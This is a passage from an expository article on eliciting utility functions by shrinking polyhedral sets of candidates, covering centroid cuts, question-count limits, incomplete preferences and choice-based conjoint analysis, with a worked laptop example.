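# Eliciting a utility function by shrinking the set of candidates: polyhedral, regret-based and gamble-query methods

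## An unknown utility function as a set of candidates

Preference elicitation means working out what a person wants by asking questions. Decision analysts use it to advise on investments and medical treatments, and market researchers use it to learn which product features matter to a buyer. The goal is usually to find a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes more. A few answers are almost never enough to determine this function. The analyst can pick the single function that best fits the answers, or keep every function that fits and choose the next question so that its answer will eliminate many of them. In geometric terms, the remaining functions form the *feasible set* (sometimes called the ambiguity set), and each answer can cut off part of it.

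### Utility, lotteries and scale

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard model is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s. A lottery that yields outcome $x_k$ with probability $p_k$ has expected utility $\sum_k p_k u(x_k)$, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) applies the model to decision trees, where each plan of action amounts to a lottery over the end points of the tree. One plan in the paper's example yields 6 with probability 0.6375, 13 with probability 0.2275 and 19 with probability 0.135, so its expected utility is $0.6375\,u(6) + 0.2275\,u(13) + 0.135\,u(19)$. The analyst knows the probabilities but not the three utilities, so the expression is linear in the unknowns,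 and the geometry of the set of candidate utility functions depends on this linearity.

The numbers in a utility function are partly a convention. If we replace a utility function $u$ with $au + b$, where $a$ is positive, every lottery's expected utility changes from $E$ to $aE + b$. The ranking of lotteries stays the same, so no choice could reveal which of the two functions is right. Economists call utility unique up to positive affine transformation. Without a normalization, the feasible set would hold infinitely many rescaled copies of each candidate, and an analyst would never finish eliminating them. Benabbou and Perny keep one copy of each function by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. Subtracting $u(\text{worst})$ and dividing by $u(\text{best}) - u(\text{worst})$ puts any utility function into this form, as long as the person prefers the best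 outcome to the worst.

The most direct way to write down a utility function is to list its values. Boutilier (2014), in the lecture slides *Utility Elicitation*, gives such a list for cars: car 7, the best, has utility 1, car 3 has 0.85, and car 22, the worst, has 0. The classic question for finding these values is the *standard gamble*, in which the person chooses between car 3 for certain and a lottery that yields car 7 with probability $\lambda$ and car 22 otherwise. Because car 7 has utility 1 and car 22 has utility 0, the lottery's expected utility is $\lambda$. Choosing the sure car therefore implies $u(\text{car 3}) \ge \lambda$, and choosing the lottery implies $u(\text{car 3}) \le \lambda$.

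The question can ask for the $\lambda$ at which the person is indifferent, here 0.85. The answer gives the utility directly, but Boutilier considers the precision it requires unreasonable. The easier version fixes $\lambda$ and asks for a yes or no, which only narrows the interval in which the utility lies.

Lists become impractical when options are combinations of features, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The usual solution is to describe an option by its attributes, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and assume a linear utility $u(x) = v_1x_1 + \dots + v_Nx_N$, where the weight $v_i$ is the *partworth* of attribute $i$. The scale is still arbitrary, because doubling every partworth doesn't change any choice. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions*,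 fix the scale by requiring the partworths to sum to 1. The last partworth is then 1 minus the sum of the others, so the unknown vector has only $N-1$ free coordinates.

A linear utility function cannot represent every preference. It is a special case of additive utility, in which each attribute contributes regardless of the rest. According to Boutilier, an additive function for choices among lotteries exists if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute, taken by itself, the same probabilities. For example, one coin toss might be between a fast red car and a slow grey one, and another between a fast grey car and a slow red one. Both tosses give even chances for speed and for color, so a person with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. Someone who likes speed and red paint, but mainly wants to avoid a car that is both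 slow and grey, would prefer the second toss, so no set of partworths can describe their preferences.

### From an answer to an inequality

Suppose the person chooses option A over option B, and the choice reflects the person's true utility. Then the unknown partworths satisfy

$$v \cdot (x^A - x^B) \ge 0.$$

This is a linear inequality in $v$. The partworths that make the two sides equal form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), called the query's *cut*. The analyst keeps the side of the cut that is consistent with the answer. The cut depends only on the difference between the options, so adding the same feature to both does not move it.

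Other kinds of answer work the same way. If a utility function is a list of values and the person prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, the inequality is $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,u(x_k) \ge 0$. The answer to a yes-or-no standard gamble bounds a single entry of the list. Boutilier notes that picking a favorite from a menu of $m$ options yields $m-1$ inequalities, since the favorite is preferred to each of the others.

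A region that satisfies finitely many linear inequalities is a polyhedron. If the feasible set starts as one, it remains one after every answer, though it may gain or lose faces. The whole procedure, as Wei and colleagues set it out, is a loop:

1. The analyst writes down an initial polyhedron $\mathcal{P}^0$ from whatever is already clear, for instance that no weight is negative.
2. Looking at the current polyhedron $\mathcal{P}^{k-1}$, the analyst designs a query, a pair of options A and B.
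3. The person chooses one of them.
4. The analyst intersects $\mathcal{P}^{k-1}$ with the half-space $v \cdot (x^A - x^B) \ge 0$ if the choice was A, or with the opposite half-space if it was B. The result is $\mathcal{P}^k$.
5. If $\mathcal{P}^k$ has reached a prescribed size, the loop stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Step 4 assumes, as Wei and colleagues state explicitly, that the person has exactly one true utility function and that nobody makes a mistake in giving or recording an answer. Under this assumption, the true partworths satisfy every inequality, so they stay in the set. A single wrong answer can remove them permanently, because later cuts only shrink the set further.

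Step 5 can also depend on the decision instead of the size of the set. Benabbou and Perny call a plan possibly optimal if it is the best plan for at least one utility function in the feasible set. Their example tree allows eight plans, only three of which are possibly optimal before the person answers any questions. An analyst who only has to recommend a plan can stop once one plan is best for every function in the set, or once a plan is guaranteed to give the person nearly as much utility as the best plan would, even if much of the utility function is still unknown.

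### A running example with three attributes

A shopper judges laptops on speed, battery life and lightness, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights on these attributes, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, are nonnegative and sum to 1. The shopper's true weights are $(0.15, 0.6, 0.25)$, but the analyst doesn't know them. Because $v_3 = 1 - v_1 - v_2$, each candidate weight vector can be plotted as a point $(v_1, v_2)$ in the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The triangle has area 1/2. Its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points, is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

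In query 1, the shopper chooses between a laptop with perfect speed and nothing else, $(1,0,0)$, and one with perfect battery life and nothing else, $(0,1,0)$. The shopper's utilities for them are 0.15 and 0.6, so the shopper chooses the second, and the analyst keeps the points with $v_2 \ge v_1$.

In query 2, the shopper chooses between the battery laptop $(0,1,0)$ and the middling laptop $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Since the weights sum to 1, the middling laptop has utility 1/2 whatever the weights are. Like a standard gamble, the query therefore compares an unknown number, $v_2$, with a known one. The shopper chooses the battery laptop, so the analyst keeps only the weights with $v_2 \ge \tfrac12$.

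| Stage | New inequality | Corners $(v_1, v_2)$ | Area | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $v_1, v_2 \ge 0$ and $v_1 + v_2 \le 1$ | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| After query 1 | $v_2 \ge v_1$ | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1 |
| After query 2 | $v_2 \ge 1/2$ | (0, 1/2), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | 1/8 | 0.71 |

The second answer makes the first inequality redundant, because if battery life has at least half the total weight, speed cannot have more weight than battery life. The answers still don't determine whether speed or lightness has more weight. At the corner $(0, \tfrac12)$ the weights are $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so speed has no weight, and at the corner $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ they are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, so lightness has none.

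The analyst can still predict some choices that the shopper has never faced, such as the choice between laptop X, with scores $(0.5, 0.8, 0)$, and laptop Y, with scores $(0.9, 0.3, 0.3)$. The difference in utility is linear in the weights, so its smallest value over a bounded polyhedron occurs at a corner, and the analyst only needs to check the three corners of the final triangle. X leads by 0.10 at the first corner, 0.50 at the second and 0.05 at the third, so it leads everywhere in the triangle and the analyst doesn't need to ask about this pair. After query 1 alone, the analyst could not yet predict this choice, because Y led by 0.30 at the corner $(0,0)$, where all the weight falls on lightness.

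### Sets and probability distributions

A feasible set separates possible candidates from impossible ones but does not rank the possible ones by how likely they are. In the Bayesian approach, the analyst starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, called the prior, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each answer. Wei and colleagues describe this as a complement to the set-based approach, since a distribution can accommodate wrong answers. An answer that fits a candidate badly lowers that candidate's probability instead of eliminating it.

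The two approaches are closely related. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, point out that polyhedral methods implicitly assume a uniform prior on the partworths. Suppose the prior is uniform over the initial triangle and answers are always correct. Ties aside, each candidate then either predicts the observed answer with certainty or makes it impossible. Bayes' rule deletes the candidates that make it impossible and leaves the others equally likely. The revised distribution is therefore uniform on the feasible set, and the probability of any region within that set is the region's share of the set's area.

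In the running example, the set left after two answers doesn't determine whether the shopper would choose pure speed, $(1,0,0)$, or pure lightness, $(0,0,1)$. The line $v_1 = v_3$ runs from the corner $(0,1)$ of the final triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side and splits the area in half, so under the uniform prior each answer has a 50 percent chance. A prior built from the records of earlier customers might give one answer 80 percent on the same set. The prediction that the shopper prefers X to Y holds for every remaining candidate, so it holds under any prior confined to the initial triangle. The hidden uniform prior starts to matter when an analyst treats half the volume as half the probability, or takes the middle of the set as an estimate.

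A distribution over partworths can also describe how tastes vary across a population of customers, as it often does in market research. Such a distribution would remain spread out even if the analyst knew each customer's partworths exactly.

### People who cannot rank every pair

So far the set has represented the analyst's uncertainty about a person's single utility function, but the person may not have one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, meaning that for any two lotteries the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone choosing between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in good health may be unable to say that they prefer one or that they are indifferent. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without this assumption.

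Sets of utility functions turn out to be the right description of such a person. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, look for a set $U$ such that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p \succsim q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

The person likes $p$ at least as much as $q$ exactly when every function in $U$ gives $p$ at least as high an expected utility as $q$. If some functions give $p$ a higher expected utility and others give $q$ a higher one, the person does not rank the two lotteries.

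Dubra and colleagues keep two of the usual axioms. Independence means that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves a preference. Continuity means that a preference that holds between corresponding terms of two convergent sequences of lotteries also holds between their limits. If the prizes form a compact metric space (as any finite list or closed interval of money does), a reflexive and transitive preference satisfies both axioms if and only if a closed, convex set $U$ of continuous functions represents it. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preference exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone once all constant functions are added. For a complete preference with one utility function $u$, this means that $u$ can be replaced by any $au + b$ with $a > 0$.

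Aumann's approach used a single utility function. If the person strictly prefers $p$ to $q$, then $p$ has the higher expected utility, and if the person is indifferent, the two have equal expected utility. The converses do not hold, and Dubra and colleagues object that one cannot recover the preference from such a function.

Suppose a shopper prefers one laptop to another exactly when every weight vector in the final triangle gives it a higher utility. The average of the three corners, $(\tfrac16, \tfrac23, \tfrac16)$, is a utility of Aumann's kind, because whenever the corners agree, the average agrees with them. But it gives pure speed and pure lightness the same utility of 1/6, as if the shopper were indifferent, when the shopper cannot rank them. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one theorem of the original paper was false as stated. The theorem does hold when finitely many linear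 functions define the preference, as the three corners do in the laptop example.

Beliefs can be incomplete as well as values. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choices without given probabilities. The result is a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world.

An ignorant analyst and an undecided person can thus lead to the same polyhedron, but questioning affects them differently. If the shopper has one true vector of weights, every correct answer is informative and the set can shrink toward a point. If the whole triangle represents the shopper's preferences, the set should not shrink below the triangle. A shopper who must choose between pure speed and pure lightness will still pick one, and the half-space update will then delete weights that were part of the shopper's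 preferences. Asked again on another day, the shopper may pick the other laptop, and the two answers together leave only the line on which speed and lightness count equally. Assuming a unique true utility function is therefore a substantive claim about people, and a questionnaire made up of forced choices is a poor way to test it.

### Early methods, 1976 to 1984

Researchers were narrowing sets of weights by questioning decades before the term "polyhedral method" appeared. Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, studied planning problems with several objectives, such as cost and quality. They assumed that the planner has an implicit utility function, which in the basic case is linear in the objectives. They asked the planner yes-or-no questions about trade-offs and proved that the method converges.

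*A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm* (Kaliszewski and Zionts, 2004) uses a planner's answers to constrain the weights $\lambda_i$. The planner compares a trial plan with neighboring plans, each at an adjacent corner of the set of achievable results. If the planner prefers the trial results $y^{tr}$ to a neighbor's results $y^a$, the weights must satisfy $\sum_i \lambda_i y^{tr}_i > \sum_i \lambda_i y^a_i$. If the two plans are too alike to compare, the planner instead says whether they would like a change in the proportions $y^a - y^{tr}$, which gives the same kind of inequality. The next trial plan comes from a weight vector inside the narrowed set of weights.

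When the planner's real utility is nonlinear, the inequalities may eventually contradict one another and leave no possible weights, so the analyst will notice that the linear model has failed. Some of the constraints must then be dropped. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, an extension of the method from the State University of New York at Buffalo, addresses this case.

A second line of work started from imprecise statements. *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984) represents the alternatives' scores and the trade-off weights as sets of possible values. It also uses the person's stated preferences between whole alternatives to determine weights, and gives procedures for locating inconsistencies. The model was part of a University of Virginia project that produced a decision aid called ARIADNE.

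In *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support*, Sage and White (1984) give an example with three weights that sum to 1 and lie between 0.1 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. Alternative *a* scores $(0, 1, 0)$. Alternative *b* scores 1 on the first attribute, 0 on the second and between 0.6 and 0.8 on the third. Solving a linear program gives the weights and third score least favorable to *b*, which are $(0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$ and 0.6. Even then the two alternatives tie, so *b* is never worse than *a*, and the person can discard *a* without settling on any weights. Comparing $A$ alternatives this way takes at most $A(A-1)$ linear programs.

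The method stays linear only if no unknowns are multiplied together. When both the probabilities and the weights are imprecise, it needs quadratic programs and is generally no longer guaranteed to find every dominated alternative. ARIADNE could also run in reverse, which Sage and White called inverse aiding. The person ranks some alternatives as wholes, and linear programs find the bounds on the weights that fit the ranking. Very few rankings are enough to give useful bounds, but the computation becomes cumbersome when there are many.

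The motive for these methods was practical. *Preference Programming*, a later account of them, notes that complete information about preferences can take a lot of effort to obtain, and that people pressed to specify more than they feel confident about may distrust the results. Neither of the early lines of work chose questions by how much they would shrink the set. The Zionts–Wallenius algorithm drew its comparisons from the plans neighboring the current trial, and ARIADNE let the user decide what to specify next and how precisely.

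## How fast a question can shrink the set

After two answers, the shopper's feasible set has a quarter of its original area and half of its original diameter. The area and diameter shrink together only because the new triangle has the same shape as the old one. When the shape changes, a question that greatly reduces one may barely reduce the other, so the analyst has to choose a measure before looking for the fastest question.

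### Measures of size

When the prior is uniform, a set's *volume* (area, when there are only two free weights) is proportional to its probability. Any candidate the analyst picks as an estimate is at most the set's *diameter* away from the truth. Wei and colleagues use a related measure, the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the set.

*Width* depends on a direction. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, define the width of a set $K$ along a unit vector $u$ as

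$$w(K,u) = \max_{x,y \in K} u \cdot (x-y).$$

The diameter is the largest of these widths. For a linear utility function, the widths also determine how precisely the analyst can predict an option's utility. The possible utilities of an option with attributes $x$ span an interval of length $\|x\|$ times the width in the direction of $x$. In the triangle left after two answers, the pure-speed laptop's utility can be anything from 0 to 0.5, while the middling laptop's is exactly 0.5.

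For a utility curve over money, the counterpart is the *range of utility at a point*, the gap between the highest and lowest values that the remaining curves take at a given amount. Suppose $u(\$0) = 0$, $u(\$100) = 1$ and the person dislikes risk, so the curve is concave. Then $u(\$50)$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and a standard gamble with $\lambda = 0.75$ halves this range whatever the answer. The range at \$25 may shrink by less. It starts as 0.25 to 1, and if the person takes the sure \$50, it narrows only to 0.375 to 1.

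A measure for the whole curve has to combine the ranges at different points. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) compares elicitation methods over 50 queries using distances between curves, including the Kolmogorov distance (the largest vertical gap) and the Kantorovich distance (the area between the curves). It also notes that the true curve's relative position within the set changes from query to query. The error of a central estimate can therefore rise even while the set shrinks.

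Lobel and colleagues use a thin rectangle to show that a cut can halve a set's volume without reducing its width in its longest direction. Cutting a rectangle 1 unit long and 0.1 wide through the middle, either lengthwise or crosswise, halves its area, but only the crosswise cut makes it shorter.

| Number of cuts | Area | Diameter, cutting lengthwise | Diameter, cutting across |
|---|---|---|---|
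| 0 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.001 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 1.000 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 1.000 | 0.160 |

In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) prefer cuts across the longest axis of the set, because a cut along that axis adds precision where the analyst already has it.

A small diameter guarantees a small volume, but Tosh and Dasgupta (2017), in *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, point out that in general no procedure can reduce the diameter at a steady rate. Suppose the feasible set is a ball in nine dimensions. Any eight hyperplanes through its center share a line, so after eight such cuts at least one full diameter of the ball remains. If the cuts are perpendicular to one another, they leave only 1/256 of the volume.

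### The counting limit

An analyst who asks $k$ yes-or-no questions can receive at most $2^k$ different sequences of answers, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Each sequence leads to one final set, or cell, and the cells together must cover the starting set.

Suppose a product has ten attributes, so nine weights are free, and each of the nine can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. To shrink the set tenfold in every direction, the analyst needs every final cell to fit inside a box with sides of 0.1, which has a volume of $10^{-9}$. Covering the starting box takes at least a billion such cells, so the number of questions $k$ must satisfy $2^k \ge 10^9$, which gives $k \ge 29.9$. The analyst therefore needs at least 30 questions in the worst case. Under a uniform prior, the average number of questions is also at least 29.9.

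The simple strategy of halving the range of each weight four times comes close to this limit, reducing each range to a sixteenth with 36 questions in all. Lobel and colleagues prove a general lower bound from the same case, a box in which finding the unknown vector amounts to $d$ separate binary searches.

The number 30 depends on the starting box and the kind of question. If the weights must also be nonnegative and sum to 1, the starting region has only 1/362,880 of the box's volume, and the same count shows only that the analyst needs at least 12 questions. A choice among four products has four possible answers, so $k$ such choices can separate $4^k$ cells, and the minimum for the box falls from 30 to 15.

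### Cuts through the centroid

A yes-or-no question can guarantee at most a halving of the set's volume. In any direction, some cut halves the volume exactly, but finding it requires estimating the volumes of the two pieces, which Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, calls tractable but inconvenient. A cut through the centroid, the average of all points in the set, divides the volume reasonably evenly in every direction.

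Grünbaum (1960), in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes*, proved that if a hyperplane passes through the centroid of a convex body $K$ in $d$ dimensions, each side contains at least $(d/(d+1))^d$ of the volume. Whatever the answer, the surviving set $K'$ therefore satisfies

$$\operatorname{vol}(K') \le \left[1 - \left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^d\right] \operatorname{vol}(K) < \left(1 - \frac1e\right)\operatorname{vol}(K).$$

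The bound is 1/2 in one dimension, 5/9 in two and about 61 percent in nine. It stays below $1 - 1/e$, about 63 percent, for any number of attributes.

The proof compares the body with a cone. The centroid of a cone lies $d/(d+1)$ of the way from the tip to the base, so a cut through it parallel to the base leaves a smaller cone at the tip. Each of the smaller cone's $d$ dimensions is scaled by $d/(d+1)$, so it has $(d/(d+1))^d$ of the original volume. Grünbaum shows that no cut through the centroid of a convex body divides its volume less evenly.

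A triangle is a two-dimensional cone, so the shopper's triangle should attain the bound. Its centroid is $(\tfrac16, \tfrac23)$. Suppose query 3 is a choice between the battery laptop $(0,1,0)$ and an all-round laptop that scores 2/3 on everything. The cut is the line $v_2 = \tfrac23$, which passes through the centroid parallel to a side. The part above the line has area 1/18, which is 4/9 of the triangle's area of 1/8, and the part below has the other 5/9. The shopper's true weight on battery life is 0.6, so they choose the all-round laptop and the analyst keeps the larger part.

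The choice between pure speed and pure lightness also gives a cut through the centroid, and it halves the area exactly. It is nevertheless the worse question if the analyst cares about the diameter in the $(v_1, v_2)$ plane:

| Query 3 | Cut | Largest share of area that can remain | Largest diameter that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure speed or pure lightness | $v_1 = v_3$ | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| Battery laptop or all-round laptop | $v_2 = 2/3$ | 5/9 | 0.53 |

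If the shopper preferred speed, the first question would leave the triangle's longest side intact. But this comparison depends on the coordinates. When all three weights are used as axes, the triangle is equilateral, and either question can leave a whole side of length 0.71. Shares of area are the same in both plots.

The set that remains after a cut is still convex, so the theorem also applies to the next cut. With nine free weights, 43 cuts, each through the centroid of the remaining set, are enough to shrink the volume to a billionth of its original size, compared with a minimum of 30. The remaining set may still be wide in some directions.

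Lobel and colleagues show that a set's widths can shrink much more slowly than its volume. In their problem, a seller prices products one at a time and learns only whether each one sells. The product fixes the direction of the cut, and the seller controls only its position. Suppose the feasible set is a nine-dimensional simplex (the analogue of a triangle) that is already very thin in eight directions. A cut across the ninth direction, through the centroid, can remove 61 percent of the volume while making the set only 10 percent shorter. Most of the lost volume comes from the eight thin directions, where the seller had nothing left to learn.

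In the worst case, the centroid rule makes on the order of $d^2 \log(1/(\epsilon\sqrt d))$ guesses that are off by more than $\epsilon$. Another algorithm reduces the number of such guesses to the order of $d\log(d/\epsilon)$. Once the set is thin in some directions, this algorithm replaces it with a cylinder, so that tapering in those directions no longer pulls the centroid toward one end. An analyst who designs both products in a comparison has an easier problem than the seller, because the analyst can choose a comparison that cuts across the set's longest axis.

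Computing a centroid exactly is #P-hard, so it is impractical when there are many attributes. An approximation from random sampling is good enough, because a cut that narrowly misses the centroid still leaves at least $1/e^2$ of the volume, about 14 percent, on each side. The polyhedral method instead uses the analytic center, which is easier to compute.

### The case for even splits

Suppose a question divides the set into shares $p$ and $1-p$ of its volume, and all candidates are equally likely. The answer leaves the share $p$ with probability $p$ and the share $1-p$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected remaining share is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Toubia and colleagues use this calculation to argue for "choice balance", because the sum is smallest at $p = \tfrac12$. An even split always leaves half the set, while an 80–20 split leaves 68 percent on average and 80 percent at worst.

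This argument is sound if every answer is correct, the analyst either has a uniform prior or cares about the worst case, the analyst can put the cut anywhere, and the whole utility function matters. Real questionnaires can violate any of these conditions, with different consequences for each.

If the person answers every question wrongly 10 percent of the time, an even split is still the most informative question, although it yields about 0.53 bits instead of 1. The update has to change, however. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, reweights the candidates after each answer, much as the Bayesian approach does. Even splits become questionable when mistakes are more common between options of similar utility. A cut through the middle of the set compares two options that a central estimate values equally, so a person whose tastes are near that estimate is more likely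 to get this question wrong than any other.

When the prior is not uniform, the analyst should halve the probability instead of the volume. If the records of earlier customers make the question about speed and lightness an 80–20 split, the analyst would learn more from a question with a more even split. An analyst who wants a guarantee for every possible customer can ignore the records and keep halving the volume.

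An analyst can realistically choose any cut only if they can invent products. Wei and colleagues prove that if attributes can take any values, then for every cut there is a pair of products that produces it. For a cut through the point $c$ with normal vector $\alpha$, the two products must differ by $-\alpha \cdot c$ on the last attribute and by $\alpha_i - \alpha \cdot c$ on each other attribute $i$. With $c = (\tfrac16, \tfrac23)$ and $\alpha = (0,1)$, the differences are $-\tfrac23$ for speed, $\tfrac13$ for battery life and $-\tfrac23$ for lightness, which is the battery laptop minus the all-round laptop. However, Dasgupta notes that artificial queries can be unnatural and bewildering to the people who answer them. Gambles are more restrictive than products, because a choice between a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes cannot produce every cut in the space of utility curves.

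Finally, the analyst may not need the whole function. Once the analyst knows that the shopper prefers laptop X to laptop Y, asking about speed and lightness would halve the set without changing which of the two to recommend. Minimax regret is a measure of the set's size that suits this situation. It is the smallest worst-case loss of utility that an available option can guarantee. Tosh and Dasgupta make a similar point about prediction. They measure the distance between two candidates by the fraction of cases in which their predictions differ, and conclude that shrinking the probability of the remaining set is not the best strategy when the aim is a low error rate.

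### Choosing from a finite list

Most companies and advisers have a catalogue of products or investments, and each pair in it gives one fixed cut. Many of these cuts miss the feasible set, as the cut between X and Y does after two answers. The others may all pass near its edge. Nowak notes that there may be no question that splits the candidates evenly.

Dasgupta gives an extreme case in which an unknown line separates $m$ points around a circle into two groups. Choices between products have the same structure, because a linear utility function sorts differences between products into those that favor the first option and those that favor the second. In terms of feasible sets, the example is like a list of $m$ questions, each of which can cut a different sliver off the edge. If the truth lies in the middle, each answer removes only one sliver, so the analyst must ask all $m$ questions to rule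 out every sliver. If every possible grouping is equally likely, however, the average number of questions grows only like $\log m$.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, found the same contrast when the goal is to rank $n$ items. They place the items at known points in $d$-dimensional space and assume that a person prefers whichever item is closer to an unknown ideal point. This framework also covers linear utility functions. The ideal point's position determines the ranking, and the number of possible rankings grows like $n^{2d}$, far more slowly than the $n!$ conceivable orders. For 100 items in a plane, their formula gives about 12 million rankings, so the counting limit is 24 questions, compared with 525 if every order were possible. In two or more dimensions, however, some arrangements of the items require at least $n-1$ questions in the worst case.

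Their algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new item with the earlier ones. Before each comparison, it checks whether the previous answers already imply the result, and it asks the person only if they don't. When $k$ items are in place, the chance that a given comparison is still open is on the order of $1/k^2$. A new item has $k$ possible comparisons, so it needs about $1/k$ questions on average, and adding these up over $n$ items gives a total proportional to $\log n$. With the dimension $d$ included, the average total is at most a constant times $d \log n$. In simulations with 100 items in 1 to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the counting limit.

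This algorithm doesn't look for even splits, so skipping redundant questions is enough to get most of the benefit of adaptive questioning here. Questions chosen at random do far worse. With 100 items in a plane, an analyst who draws pairs at random needs about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs for a 50% chance of determining the ranking.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the map of the items is. Jamieson and Nowak also tested an error-tolerant version on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. On a two-dimensional map, it requested 14.5 percent of the comparisons, and its rankings differed from the listeners' judgments on 31 percent of pairs. The map differed from those judgments on 23 percent, so most of the error came from the map rather than from asking too few questions.

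### Planning more than one question ahead

Choosing the most even split available at each step is a myopic rule, which computer scientists call generalized binary search. If the analyst can place every cut freely and wants to reduce the volume, planning ahead cannot improve on this rule, because halving the set $k$ times leaves $2^{-k}$ of the volume, which is the counting limit. Planning ahead can help when the list of questions is finite, because the most even split now may leave a set that the remaining questions divide unevenly.

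Dasgupta describes candidates that fall into several dense clusters, each quick to search. The best plan first finds the right cluster, but the myopic rule may not choose the questions that do this, because other questions can eliminate more candidates at the start. An uneven prior can greatly increase the number of extra questions the myopic rule needs. In one construction with 41 candidates, the best plan needs fewer than 3 questions on average and the myopic rule needs at least 10.

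The same paper proves that if the best plan needs $Q^*$ questions on average, the myopic rule needs at most $4Q^*\ln(1/\pi_{\min})$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. For a million equally likely candidates, this bound is about 55 times $Q^*$, which is too loose to help much in designing a questionnaire. However, finding the best plan is NP-complete in general, so the analyst usually can't compute it.

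Nowak obtains a much stronger guarantee under two conditions. First, any two questions must be linked by a chain of neighbors, where two questions are neighbors if at most $k$ candidates imply different answers to them. Second, some random mixture of the questions must give every candidate a roughly even chance of implying yes. If most of the remaining candidates imply yes to one question and most imply no to another, the majority answer must change somewhere along the chain between them. At most $k$ candidates change their answer at each step, so the split near that point must be close to even unless few candidates are left. In the best case, with $k = 1$ and a perfectly balanced mixture, each question eliminates at least a third of the remaining candidates. A million candidates then require at most 35 questions, compared with a counting limit of 20.

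These results give the number of questions needed to identify one candidate exactly. A market researcher more often has a fixed number of questions and wants the remaining candidates to be as similar as possible, a problem that Dasgupta left open in 2004. Choosing each question for its immediate reduction in the diameter of the remaining set does not work. On the nine-dimensional ball, none of the first eight questions can guarantee any reduction, so the rule gives no basis for choosing one question over another.

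Tosh and Dasgupta avoid this problem by considering many pairs of candidates instead of only the farthest pair. Their algorithm samples pairs from the current set. For each available question and each possible answer, it adds up the distances within the pairs whose members would both survive. It then asks the question for which the larger of the two sums is smallest. On the ball, any cut through the center leaves only a quarter of the pairs intact on either side, so the sum falls from the first question. The measure has to reflect the number of surviving pairs as well as the distances within them, because Tosh and Dasgupta construct examples in which many questions separate distant candidates well, yet every question can leave the average distance between the survivors almost unchanged.

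## The polyhedral method

Market researchers want to learn about many product features but can ask each customer only a few questions. Their standard technique is *conjoint analysis*, in which the researcher describes hypothetical products, or *profiles*, by their features, collects people's judgments of whole profiles and infers the partworth of each feature. In the choice-based version, people pick the profile they like best, much as they would in a shop. Toubia and colleagues give an example from the redesign of a Polaroid camera, in which people can choose one of four cameras that differ in price, picture quality and five other features, or choose to buy none.

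The researchers ran a study for a business school that wanted to know what executives look for in a degree program. The programs had eight features with three or four levels each, which allows 11,664 different programs, and respondents could comfortably answer 12 questions. Even if the researchers set the partworth of each feature's worst level to 0 and fix the scale, 17 partworths remain unknown. By the counting argument, 12 choices among four programs give no more information than 24 yes-or-no questions, which is only enough to halve the range of each partworth once or twice.

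Researchers usually make up for the missing answers by pooling respondents. They ask everyone the same questions, or random ones, and then use *hierarchical Bayes* estimation to estimate how partworths vary across the population and, from that, to fill in what one person's answers don't determine. They can also improve the questions with pretest data or managers' judgments, which is called aggregate customization, but everyone still gets the same questionnaire.

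The polyhedral method instead adapts each question to the respondent's earlier answers. Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, developed it for web surveys, where respondents lose patience quickly but companies want to screen many features.

### Ratings and choices

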